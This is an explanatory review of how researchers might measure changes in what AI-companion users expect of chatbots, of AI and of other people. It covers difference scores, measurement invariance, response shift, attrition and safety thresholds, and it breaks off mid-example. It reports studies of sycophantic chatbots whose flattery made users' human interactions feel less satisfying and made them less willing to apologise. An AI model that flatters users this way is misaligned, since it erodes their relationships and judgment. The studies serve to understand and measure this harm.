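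## How are changes in users' expectations measured?

A man whose chatbot takes his side every evening may come to believe that a good friend replies within seconds and never disagrees. He might never write this in a chat, and he could still score low on every dependence questionnaire. To detect the change, researchers would have to ask what he expects of his friends before he starts using the chatbot and again some months later.

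"Expectation drift" is a descriptive label for this kind of gradual change, not the name of an established scale. Most of the studies below rely on questions written for other purposes. The closest term is "drift", which Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) define in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone. Their framework is theoretical and covers much more than expectations, including, for example, a person who begins to share political claims from a chatbot without checking them.

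If people do not notice that their expectations have shifted, asking them whether they have changed will not detect the shift. Researchers therefore have to repeat the same question over time, with a comparison group.

### Expectations of what?

A user's expectations can change about three different things:

| Target | A possible change | A question that would track it |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | The man expects it to remember his friends' names | How likely is it to remember what you told it last week? |
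| AI systems in general | He comes to believe that AI systems have feelings | Can AI systems feel upset? |
| Other people | He expects friends to answer at once | How long can a friend take to reply before it seems rude? |

Users' expectations of AI and of people can move in opposite directions. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) studied Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul. Some women lowered their expectations of the AI boyfriend when it forgot who they were. But its constant attention raised some women's standards for human partners, which Lai and Cheon call the "ideal partner effect". A questionnaire that combined both kinds of expectation in one score might show no change.

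The word "expect" can mean a prediction (my friend will probably be late) or a standard (my friend ought to be on time). Someone can hold both at once, and a chatbot might change only one. A question such as "Do you expect your partner to listen to you?" does not distinguish between them.

### Measures from older theories

Expectancy violations theory offers one way to measure expectations. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed it in the 1970s, at first to explain how people react when someone stands too close or too far away. According to the theory, people notice when someone behaves in a way they didn't expect, and they judge whether the behaviour is welcome partly by who did it. Researchers therefore ask how surprising a behaviour was and, separately, how pleasant it was.

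*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview study of 16 young adults' romantic relationships with AI companions, includes a good example of a violation. One woman, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed. It simply wished her goodnight, which upset her more because it had usually been quick to respond to her moods. She would presumably have rated the reply as both surprising and unpleasant. If she found the same kind of reply less surprising six months later, her expectations of the companion would have changed.

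A software update can violate the expectations of thousands of users on the same day. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They compared the daily tone and topics of discussion before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. This method records unprompted reactions, but only from people who post, and a change in tone does not show which expectation the new model failed to meet.

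The other theory, expectation-confirmation theory, comes from marketing. Richard Oliver proposed that customers' satisfaction depends on both how good a product is and how it compares with what they expected. In 2001, Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to explain why people keep using an information system. In his questionnaire, users report whether using the system was better than they expected. This is quick to answer, but people have to remember what they expected, and a good experience may change what they remember.

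### Why subtracting two ratings works badly

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate their expectations before they use a chatbot and their experience afterwards, then subtracting the first rating from the second. Someone who expected 4 out of 7 for understanding and experienced 6 would score +2. However, these difference scores are often much less reliable than the ratings they come from.

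Suppose each rating has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 reflects real differences between people and 0.2 is random error. Each rating then has a reliability of 0.8, which is good. Suppose also that the two ratings correlate at 0.6, because people who expect a lot tend to report a good experience. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6, or 0.8. Subtraction has cancelled much of the real variance, because the two ratings share it, but the errors are unrelated and add up to 0.4. Half of the variance in the difference scores is therefore noise. When the two ratings have equal variances, the general formula is

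reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

The reliability of difference scores would fall to 0.33 if expectation and experience ratings had a correlation of 0.7, but would be 0.75 if the correlation were 0.2. Difference scores are therefore more reliable when the gap between expectation and experience varies widely from person to person.

Low reliability mainly makes it hard to compare individuals. A researcher could not say with confidence which users the chatbot had disappointed most, or whether those users were also the loneliest. The average difference across a large group can still be accurate because random errors largely cancel out.

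Difference scores also discard information about how high or low the ratings were. A person who rates both their expectations and their experience 2 gets the same score, zero, as a person who rates both 6, although the second person is probably much happier with the chatbot. It is usually better to keep both ratings in the analysis and test how each relates to the outcome.

### What users expect of a new chatbot

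Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, compared people's views of a new chatbot with their views of a companion they already had. They first surveyed 303 US users of Replika or Character.AI on 22 measures, including how intelligent the companion seemed, how much it felt like a friend and how attached the user was to it.

Of these users, 110 then began a four-week study in which they talked once a week to a chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1, with a short instruction to act as an AI companion, listen, and keep its replies under 150 words. From the second session on, it had access to the earlier conversations. After each session, participants answered the same questions about Study Bot that they had answered about their own companion.

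The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot on some of these measures, and how many of the 22 measures differed significantly.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Feels like a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
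| Measures that differed (of 22) | 8 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

The gap between participants' views of Study Bot and of their own companions widened in week 2 and began to narrow in week 3. Hwang and colleagues report that the views had converged by week 3, but most measures still differed then. By week 4, the two sets of ratings were about as close as they had been after the first session.

The team also fitted a parabola to the gap on each measure and classed 16 measures as having converged during the study, but on all 16 the fitted gap closes only after the last session. A parabola keeps rising once it turns upwards, so if the curves continued, participants would soon rate Study Bot above their own companion, and further above it every week. Four weekly sessions are too few to support such a forecast.

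The study measured opinions of Study Bot after each session but did not measure expectations beforehand. Its results still suggest how expectations might pass from one chatbot to another. People who rated their own companion highly on a measure also tended to rate Study Bot highly on it. Participants may have assumed at first that Study Bot would resemble their companion, then adjusted when they found in week 2 that it did not. But some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce the same correlation.

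The narrowing gap has other possible explanations too. Only 84 of the 110 participants completed the fourth week, and Hwang and colleagues say those less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to drop out. The average rating could therefore have risen even if nobody changed their mind. Participants also rated their own companion only once, before the sessions began, so the study would have missed any change in that opinion. Asking what people expected just before the first session, and having them rate both chatbots every week, would have made the results much easier to interpret.

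A user's rating can also rise because the user now expects less. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had close relationships with chatbots and found that some coped with disappointment by adjusting their expectations. One woman enjoyed her companion more once she treated it as an AI product rather than a living being. Another downgraded ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. Either woman might then rate her chatbot higher even if it had not improved.

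### Beliefs about what AI is

People's expectations of a chatbot depend partly on what they think it is. Few people would expect loyalty from a search engine, but one woman interviewed by Zhang and Xie thought a romantic AI partner should be loyal, and was hurt when hers chatted happily with someone else during a role-played date.

In their four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked participants every week to rate whether they saw the AI as more like a tool (0) or a friend (100). Participants who used warm models gave ratings 14.48 points closer to "friend" than those who used cold ones, one of the largest effects in the trial. On average, participants still saw the AI as more like a tool than a friend.

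The ratings did not change significantly over the four weeks, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that people formed their view within a week and kept it. Participants first answered the question at the end of the first week, after several conversations, so they may have formed their view sooner, perhaps in the first ten minutes.

At the end of the trial, participants also answered questions about AI in general. Five were about whether AI assistants are really conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, feel upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The combined score was 4.93 points higher, out of 100, among people who had used warm models. On a separate question about how conscious AI assistants seem, the difference was 11.01 points. Apparently a chatbot's manner affects how conscious AI seems to people more than it affects what they believe on reflection. Most participants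 still believed that AI is not truly conscious.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this difference can be attributed to the chatbot's manner. But the researchers did not ask about consciousness before the trial, so comparing warm and cold models cannot show which of them changed people's minds. For example, talking every weekday to a cold model that sounds like a machine may persuade people that AI is only a machine.

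In the group that had only one session, answers to the five questions differed by just 0.88 points between warm and cold models, which was not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before their experience of one AI changes their beliefs about AI in general. However, the single-session group answered these questions about a month after their only conversation, while the four-week group answered them right after their last. One conversation may have changed people's beliefs for a few days, with the effect wearing off before anyone measured it. To test this, the researchers could question the four-week group again after a month without the chatbot.

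In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, partly to find out whether attitudes to one chatbot spill over to other AI systems. Replika users had more positive views of AI in general. This could be an effect of using Replika, but people who already like AI may also be more willing to try an AI companion. The Replika users were also older, with an average age of 39 compared with 32 for the ChatGPT users.

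### What interviews suggest about expectations of other people

The most serious worry about expectation drift is that AI companions will make other people seem disappointing. Chen and Hiniker found some support for this. One man in their study said he compared imperfect human beings with Grok, which he called a "perfect model", and that this made people's bad qualities easier to notice. Another wished that a future partner could be "a little more obedient", although he knew this was unrealistic. A woman whose companion played a millionaire chief executive said it made her think such men might be easy to find.

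The last two cases show why it matters whether "expect" means a prediction or a standard. The man's standards had risen, but he did not predict that anyone would meet them. The woman had made a mistaken prediction, which ordinary dating experience might correct.

Other participants raised their standards in ways that seem healthy. One woman's former boyfriend had never listened to her, and her chatbot made her realise she wanted someone who would. Another, whose AI companion had been possessive, said she would avoid possessive men. Several believed they had become better company. One woman described her AI relationship as a "trial run" that gave her the confidence to make friends when she started college.

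The same person could also experience mixed effects. One participant said her companion had taught her to be more patient when others lost their temper, but that she now found it harder to comfort someone who was upset.

Lower standards can be a bad sign too. One woman felt she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI companion and could therefore accept an arranged marriage without love. On a questionnaire about standards for partners, she might appear to have become less demanding, and a researcher looking only for inflated expectations would see no harm.

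Some users explain their own lives in this way in these interviews, and researchers can use their accounts to decide what a questionnaire should ask. The interviews cannot show how common such changes are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and by contacting users who had already talked publicly about their AI relationships. People whose relationship with a chatbot left no impression on them would be unlikely to volunteer.

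Interviews also cannot show that the chatbot caused a change. People's ideas about partners often develop between 18 and 25, especially after a break-up, and several participants had turned to AI during or after trouble with a human partner. Participants also described their earlier standards from memory. Chen and Hiniker warn against treating these accounts as evidence of causal effects.

The wording of interview questions can add to the problem. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimacy with conversational AI, includes a question about whether people's patience with friction and misunderstanding in human relationships has changed since they began using an AI partner. Respondents have to recall how patient they used to be, and the question suggests the AI partner as a cause of any change.

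### Surveys of standards and preferences

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Among users of AI romantic companions, 50% wished their real partner behaved more like the AI, and 56% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. Among people who chatted with one regularly, 68% found it easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with real people.

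These figures show that many users compare their partners unfavourably with an AI, at least in some respects, but not that the AI raised anyone's standards. A woman might start using an AI companion because her husband ignores her, and she would probably agree with both statements on her first day. People who do not use an AI companion cannot answer such questions, so there is no comparison group. It would be more useful to ask both users and non-users whether they wish their partner were more attentive, and to repeat the question a year later.

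The survey also links AI companions to less stable relationships. A heading in the report's summary states that they "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but the direction of causation is unclear, as the text below it acknowledges. One of the two publishers, the Institute for Family Studies, exists to strengthen marriage and family life, and the report describes AI relationships as "counterfeit". This may have influenced which questions the survey asked and how the report presents the answers, though it does not make the percentages wrong.

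Researchers can measure people's standards for partners with questionnaires that the psychologist Garth Fletcher and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Respondents rate how important various qualities are in an ideal partner. The qualities fall into three groups: warmth and trustworthiness, vitality and attractiveness, and status and resources. If people answered before and after several months with an AI companion, the scores could show which qualities they had come to value more, such as being a good listener or having money, but not whether their new standards were reasonable.

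### An experiment on satisfaction with other people

The strongest evidence about users' expectations of other people comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study with a US sample that matched the census. Over the three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between AI response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than because its advice was better.

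This experiment measured satisfaction, however, and expectation-confirmation theory implies that satisfaction can fall for two reasons. People may have started to expect more of their friends, or their conversations with friends may have become worse. The second explanation is plausible because flattering replies made people less willing to apologise in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having people judge the same situation before and after the three weeks. Participants could read about a friend who takes six hours to answer a message and then says, kindly, that the participant was partly to blame for a quarrel, and rate how good a friend this person is. If ratings fell only among people who had used the sycophantic AI, their standards would probably have risen. Varying the delay from ten minutes to two days, and the reply from full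 agreement to open criticism, would also show whether people had become less tolerant of waiting, disagreement or both.

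## Does the same score mean the same thing across people and over time?

Asking people to rate the same imaginary friend before and after an experiment gives the researcher a fixed point of comparison, but most questionnaires don't include one. If men average 45 on a dependence scale and women 40, or if one user goes from 40 to 45 in three months, the researcher has to assume that a given score means the same amount of dependence in both groups or at both times. This assumption is called measurement invariance, and there are standard tests for it.

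### The model behind the tests

The tests treat each answer on a questionnaire as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the average answer of people with an average level of the construct. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

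Suppose the English item "I feel uneasy when the chatbot is down" has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.8. A person whose dependence is one standard deviation above average should answer about 2.8. A translator picks a milder word for "uneasy", which people agree with more readily, so the intercept in the second language is 2.5. An equally dependent person who reads the translation should answer about 3.3. If all ten items on a scale had this flaw, speakers of the second language would score 5 points higher in total than equally dependent English speakers.

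Such a gap matters if a clinic uses the scale. Suppose total scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the clinic sets its cut-off 10 points above the English speakers' average. The clinic would flag 16% of English speakers and 31% of the others. The editorial *Clinical Psychometrics* describes a simulation in which a lack of invariance led to over-diagnosis in some samples.

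To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups at once and require more and more of it to be equal.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the structure of the scale |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How steeply the construct rises or falls with other things, such as loneliness |
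| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Group averages |

With metric invariance, a researcher can ask whether dependence rises as steeply with loneliness in Germany as in Turkey, but not which country is more dependent. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that the two groups' scores may still not be on the same scale. Some researchers add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances.

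At each step, researchers check how much the new requirement worsens the model's fit. They commonly accept the requirement if the comparative fit index falls by less than 0.01. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers tend not to test whether the configural model is correct. If it is wrong, equal loadings within it mean little. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* also found reporting errors when it rechecked 302 sets of tests from 128 studies. About a quarter of the articles contained at least one number that did not match the model they described.

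The tests also can't detect a shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading, as in the ten-item example. They compare items with each other, so they can detect a bad translation of one or two items, but a proportional shift across all of them looks exactly like a real difference in dependence, and the scale passes.

### Which scales researchers have tested

Most tests of AI dependence scales compare men and women. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) compared more kinds of groups, using a Turkish version of the 11-item Generative AI Dependency Scale. Among 640 people, the scale reached strict invariance across gender, age, education and five aspects of AI use and knowledge. But some groups were very small. Only 48 people did not use AI, too few for a sensitive test, and it is unclear what they meant when they rated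 their distress at losing access to it.

*Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* reports scalar invariance across gender for the LLM-D12. Wei and colleagues report invariance for their five-item scale of emotional dependence. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, did not test their Spanish scale for invariance but call for others to do so.

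| Scale | People | Compared across | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale, original | 1,333 people in the US and Singapore | Gender, cultural group | Supported |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale, Turkish | 640 people in Turkey | Gender, age, education, AI use and knowledge | Strict |
| LLM-D12, German | 402 German-speaking users | Gender | Scalar |
| Five-item emotional dependence scale | 5,855 people | Sex, school stage | Supported |
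| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, Spanish | 200 students in Paraguay | Nothing | Not tested |

Researchers sometimes compare groups without such a test. Chen, Wang and colleagues mention invariance tests for the Conversational AI Dependence Scale in a heading but report none. They then conclude that male students are more dependent than female students, and older students generally more than younger ones. These differences may be real, but men and women might also interpret the items differently.

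There is little evidence on whether scores mean the same thing across languages. Separate studies found the same two factors in the German, Spanish and Turkish versions of the LLM-D12, which suggests that its structure is the same in all three. To compare average dependence between the three countries, researchers would have to fit one model to all the answers, leaving out the item that the Turkish team dropped. Research on social media shows that much wider comparisons are possible. *Measurement invariance of the Facebook intrusion questionnaire across 25 countries* (2024) concludes that a scale of Facebook addiction is equivalent across cultures.

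The Chinese scale for trust in consumer automation seems to fail even the configural test over time, because its number of dimensions changed after people had used a product. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* reports scalar invariance across gender, age and daily use of chatbots and other online services. But that scale measures opinions about what chatbots can offer compared with human therapists, which are related to trust but not the same as it.

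### Whose answers the tests rest on

A review by Dagnino and colleagues found that many studies of AI dependence recruit students and that almost half come from China. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* of AI dependence, for example, analysed 1,258 Chinese university students, three-quarters of them women. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used a five-item scale adapted from one for smartphone addiction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* between social anxiety and resilience is a partial exception. Of its 395 participants, 58% were aged 26 to 35, but 84% had a bachelor's degree.

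Translating a scale can also change what its scores mean. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* used a Chinese version of a scale whose original form had shown gender invariance. The researchers did not have the items independently translated back into the original language, a common check for changes in meaning. They acknowledge that the Chinese items may not be equivalent to the originals, and that good reliability in their sample does not establish equivalence.

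For relational harm, the most useful comparison would be between people who use AI for work and people who use it for company. Alkan and colleagues describe their participants as professionals who use AI in their jobs. If they report distress at losing access, they may be worried about a deadline, while a person with an AI partner who reports the same distress may be grieving. Barrios and colleagues asked 200 students what they used AI for, but only 10 named emotional support, far too few to test as a separate group.

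### Stability over time

Tests over time use the same model, but compare answers from two dates, such as January and June, instead of from two groups of people. On the original Generative AI Dependency Scale, scores a week apart had a correlation of 0.87, which is some evidence of stability. But this does not show that a score keeps its meaning. If everyone became stricter in how they answered and scored 5 points lower the second time, the correlation would be the same.

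Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. The tests supported comparing scores across the three surveys, but Hu ran them on totals for groups of items rather than on single items, and a total can hide a change in what one item means.

Students' average score for social anxiety fell from 41.1 to 34.0 out of 80 between the first two measurements, more than half a standard deviation, although Hu had not assigned them any treatment. They may have become less anxious during the semester, or they may have judged themselves differently the second time. Testing single items could help distinguish these explanations and does not necessarily require a huge sample. In *The Bergen–Social Media Addiction Scale (BSMAS)*, Gomez, Zarate and colleagues tested invariance over two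 years with 276 adults, using the scale that Hu, Mao and Kim later adapted for conversational AI.

### When people change how they judge

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three types of change in people's ratings. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains the terms. Alpha change is a real change in what the person is rating. In beta change, the person's standard moves, so they now give a 3 to behaviour they once rated 2. In gamma change, the person comes to understand the subject of the question differently.

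Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in answers caused by a change in how people judge. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, proposed a model in which people adapt to illness by changing their standards, values or idea of a good life. These changes are now called recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate recalibration with a person who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then rates the same back pain at 3 after experiencing the severe pain of a kidney stone.

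The table applies both sets of terms to friendship.

| What changes | 1976 term | 1999 term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friendships | Alpha change | Not a response shift | Friends stop calling |
| The standard | Beta change | Recalibration | A reply within a day used to seem prompt and now seems slow |
| The importance of each quality | No separate term | Reprioritisation | Quick replies come to matter as much as loyalty |
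| The meaning of the idea | Gamma change | Reconceptualisation | A "good friend" comes to mean someone who never disagrees |

A change in priorities alone can change scores substantially. Suppose a woman rates her friends 90 out of 100 for loyalty and 30 for quick replies, and her overall satisfaction is a weighted average of the two. If loyalty counts twice as much to her as quick replies, her satisfaction is 70. After some months with a chatbot that answers at once, the two matter equally to her, and her satisfaction falls to 60 even though her friends have behaved the same way throughout.

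### Asking people to re-rate the past

In 1979, George Howard and colleagues proposed a way to detect such shifts. Their proposal followed a programme to reduce dogmatism whose participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that it had helped. Howard's team suspected that participants had learned to recognise dogmatism in themselves. A campaign about chatbot dependence could similarly raise people's scores by making them more aware of their habits.

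The solution was to ask people at the end to rate their earlier state again, which researchers call a "then-test". Suppose the woman rated her satisfaction with her friends at 70 in January and 60 in June. In June, the researcher also asks her to rate January again, and she now gives it 60 too.

- Change in her original ratings: 60 − 70 = −10
- Change by her June standard: 60 − 60 = 0
- Response shift: 60 − 70 = −10

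If her memory is accurate, her standard changed while her friendships stayed the same. If she had re-rated January at 70, the whole drop in her score would reflect worse friendships; at 65, half of it would. The method does not show which form of response shift occurred, because a woman whose priorities had changed, rather than her standard, would also re-rate January at 60.

The main objection to the then-test is that people may not remember how things were. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory in which people infer how they felt in the past from how they feel now and whether they think they have changed. A woman who gives a score of 60 in June and assumes that her friendships are much the same would also give 60 for January, even if her friends had been drifting away for months. Researchers using the then-test would then mistake real damage for a change in her standards.

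Expectations can also bias answers the other way, since people who believe that a chatbot has made them more sociable may remember their earlier social life as worse than it was. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, shows that interviews have similar problems. In one study, some patients forgot to mention changes or described the same problem in different words at different times. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* argues that the then-test replaces one set of biases with another.

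*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method can separate recalibration from faulty memory. To allow for some error, the researchers counted only shifts of at least 10 points out of 100. The woman's shift would just meet that threshold. But a threshold removes only small errors, and a person who wrongly assumes that nothing has changed may be off by much more.

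Bedeian and colleagues proposed a method that does not depend on memory. On each occasion, people rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. The researchers use each person's ideal ratings to estimate how that person's use of the scale has changed, then adjust the earlier ratings of how things were to match. For example, if all the woman's ideal ratings fell by one point on a five-point scale, they would subtract one point from her January ratings of her friends.

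This correction works only if her ideals have stayed the same and she has just started to use the numbers differently. Researchers who study AI companions suspect that the ideals change too, as in the "ideal partner effect". If so, the correction would be wrong, but her ideal ratings would be a useful record of what she had come to want.

Another approach predicts satisfaction from information such as how often friends meet and how long they take to reply, then checks whether people's ratings gradually move away from the predictions. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that this analysis needs at least three rounds of measurement. The prediction also has to account for everything important about the friendships, or a real change in them could look like a response shift.

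### When AI use changes the instrument

Random assignment usually protects an experiment from a flawed questionnaire, because the flaw affects both groups equally. It does not help if the chatbot itself causes the response shift. If the sycophantic AI in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues raised people's standards for their friends, that group would rate the same friendships lower than the other group would. Their lower satisfaction would still be an effect of the AI, but it would not show that their friendships had got worse.

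Researchers can reduce this problem by adding questions that leave less room for judgement, such as how many times a person ate with friends last week, or by having people rate the same fictional friend each time.

However, researchers should not treat every response shift as an error to remove. A then-test would put the woman's real change at zero, yet she is less content with her friends than she was and may start to see less of them. Her new standard is a source of bias in a study of whether chatbots damage friendships, but it is the result in a study of expectation drift. Researchers need to decide which question they are asking before they correct the scores, and should report both the original and the corrected change.

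### People who leave the study

An average can also change because different people are answering. Suppose 80 users average 40 out of 100 on a loneliness scale and another 20 average 70, for an overall average of 46. If the 20 lonelier users drop out and the other users' scores stay the same, the average falls to 40, which makes it look as if the chatbot reduced loneliness.

Hu's study lost a fifth of its participants, from 1,500 students to 1,200. The main analysis used only the students who answered all three times, which avoids the false improvement in the example but cannot show what happened to those who left. Hu also compared the starting answers of the students who stayed and those who left. This is useful but not enough, because two students may be equally lonely in the second week of the semester, and the one who becomes miserable by the tenth may be the one who stops answering.

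People who leave a chatbot trial might be bored, harmed or too busy, and each reason would bias the result differently. The best design keeps questioning people after they stop using the chatbot. Researchers can encourage people to keep answering by paying for completed questionnaires instead of conversations, and should analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned. If some people still stop answering, researchers can report how much worse or better off those people would have to be to overturn the finding.

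### Chatbots that change during the study

A company may update its chatbot while a study is running. Hu's participants used commercial products such as ChatGPT, Doubao and DeepSeek over a semester, so the chatbot they rated in the last round may not have behaved like the one they rated in the first. Even with a perfectly invariant questionnaire, their scores could have changed because the chatbot did.

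Suppose everyone in a trial starts on 1 March, and on 15 March an update makes the chatbot warmer. Attachment rises in the third week, and the researchers conclude that attachment takes two weeks to form. A control group without a chatbot would not correct this mistake, because it would show that the chatbot had an effect but not why the effect appeared in the third week.

Staggered start dates would help. If a second group starts on 22 March and becomes attached in its own third week, time with the chatbot is the likely cause. If it becomes attached within days, the update is a better explanation. Researchers should also record which version each person used, when the company discloses it.

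Researchers can avoid updates altogether by running an open model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama, but people outside the study may soon be using chatbots that behave differently. Researchers who already question users every week can also take advantage of an update by comparing users' answers before and after it, with users of an unchanged chatbot as a control group.

### Change within a person

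Suppose three people report their daily minutes with a chatbot and their loneliness, from 0 to 100, for three weeks.

| Person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes, loneliness 28 | 10 minutes, loneliness 30 | 30 minutes, loneliness 26 |
| B | 60 minutes, loneliness 46 | 50 minutes, loneliness 48 | 40 minutes, loneliness 50 |
| C | 80 minutes, loneliness 68 | 90 minutes, loneliness 66 | 70 minutes, loneliness 70 |

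Among these three people, the heavier chatbot users are lonelier. Person B averages 30 minutes a day more than person A and is 20 points lonelier, and C differs from B by the same amounts. But each person is less lonely in weeks when they use the chatbot more, by 2 points for every extra 10 minutes a day. A survey in any one of these weeks would show that heavier users are lonelier, and a reader might wrongly advise person C to cut back to feel less lonely.

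Repeated surveys can show how each person changes only if the analysis separates those changes from lasting differences between people. Hu found that students who felt more supported by chatbots in the middle of the semester were less lonely at the end, after adjusting for earlier loneliness and other factors. Hu acknowledges that the statistical model mixes lasting differences between students with changes in each student. A variant that gives each student their own baseline failed to reach a stable solution with these data. The finding therefore does not show that a student who starts to feel more support from a chatbot will become less lonely.

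*Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* warns that questionnaire items can form one set of factors when researchers compare people and another when they follow the same people from day to day. For example, users who enjoy a chatbot most may also miss it most, so answers to the two items correlate in a one-off survey. In a daily diary, however, each user may enjoy the chatbot on days when it works and miss it on days when it doesn't. Researchers therefore need to test a scale again before using it in a daily diary, even if it passed its tests in a one-off survey.

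To study change within people, researchers should question them many times and compare each person with their own average. To test whether a chatbot causes the change, they could also randomise which weeks each participant uses it. This design suits effects that fade quickly, such as a change in mood. If months of use have raised someone's expectations of their friends, a week off is unlikely to lower them, so researchers would have to follow separate randomised groups for much longer.

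## What happens when these scores become safety metrics?

A company that uses a dependence score to decide whether to release a chatbot has to turn the score into a yes or a no, whereas a researcher can publish it with its uncertainties and leave readers to interpret it. The company therefore needs a threshold, and evidence that people whose scores cross it come to harm. To compare two chatbots, or this year's version with last year's, it also has to keep the measurement the same. Because the company now has a reason to want a good score, the score has to be hard to improve without improving the chatbot.

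### Where to draw the line

Scales of AI dependence have no accepted clinical cut-off. To set one, researchers would normally give the scale to people whom clinicians had also interviewed, then see which cut-off best separates people with a real impairment from everyone else. Suppose they did this with a scale that runs from 6 to 30:

| Cut-off | Impaired people above it | Unimpaired people below it | Youden's index |
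|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 70% | 0.65 |
| 18 | 85% | 88% | 0.73 |
| 21 | 60% | 97% | 0.57 |

Youden's index adds the two proportions and subtracts 1. It is highest at 18, so many researchers would choose 18. But the index gives equal weight to missing 10% of impaired people and wrongly flagging 10% of the others. A company that only wants to show a gentle message could reasonably use 15, while one that plans to restrict accounts should use 21 or higher.

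The second column is the harder problem, because clinicians have no agreed diagnosis of AI dependence to apply in the interviews. Researchers sometimes define high scorers statistically instead, for example as the top 5% of a sample. This fixes the share of users who count as dependent in advance. If a safer chatbot halved everyone's score and the researchers recalculated the cut-off, that share would still be 5%. The proposed boundary for "overtrust" on the Human-Computer Trust Scale has a similar weakness, because it is not based on evidence of harm.

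### The smallest change that matters

Suppose a developer modifies a chatbot and its users' average dependence score falls by 2 points out of 100. With enough users, a drop that small will be statistically significant even if it makes no difference to anyone's life. Medical researchers address this problem by estimating a minimal important difference, the smallest change in a score that patients would care about. They usually ask people at the second measurement whether they are better, worse or about the same, and by how much. If the scores of those who say "a little worse" have risen by 7 points on average, 7 is a reasonable estimate. Like the then-test, this method depends on people remembering how they were.

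Trials of chatbots have not established such a figure for dependence. For example, nobody knows whether the 6-point difference in separation distress between warm and cold models in the UK trial would affect a person's sleep or work.

A change can also be too small to detect in one person. If a scale has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points. Comparing two measurements of the same person involves two such errors, so a change has to exceed about 1.96 × √2 × 4, or 11 points, before a clinician can be fairly sure it is real. If the minimal important difference is 7, some changes that matter to the person will be too small to distinguish from measurement error. The scale could still detect a 7-point change in the average of a large group.

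### Averages and weights

An average can improve while some users get much worse. Imagine that 95 of 100 users gain 2 points of wellbeing from a chatbot and the other five lose 30. The average rises by 0.4, so this chatbot would score higher than one that had no effect. A company could instead report how many users got worse by more than a set amount, minus the number who would have done so anyway. The estimate of one extra case of "dependency" for every 23 people given a warm model is a measure of this kind, although the rule for counting cases was poor.

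Safety metrics often combine several scores into one, which requires deciding how much each score counts. Suppose testers rate two chatbots from 0 to 100 on how well they comfort users and how well they protect users' independence.

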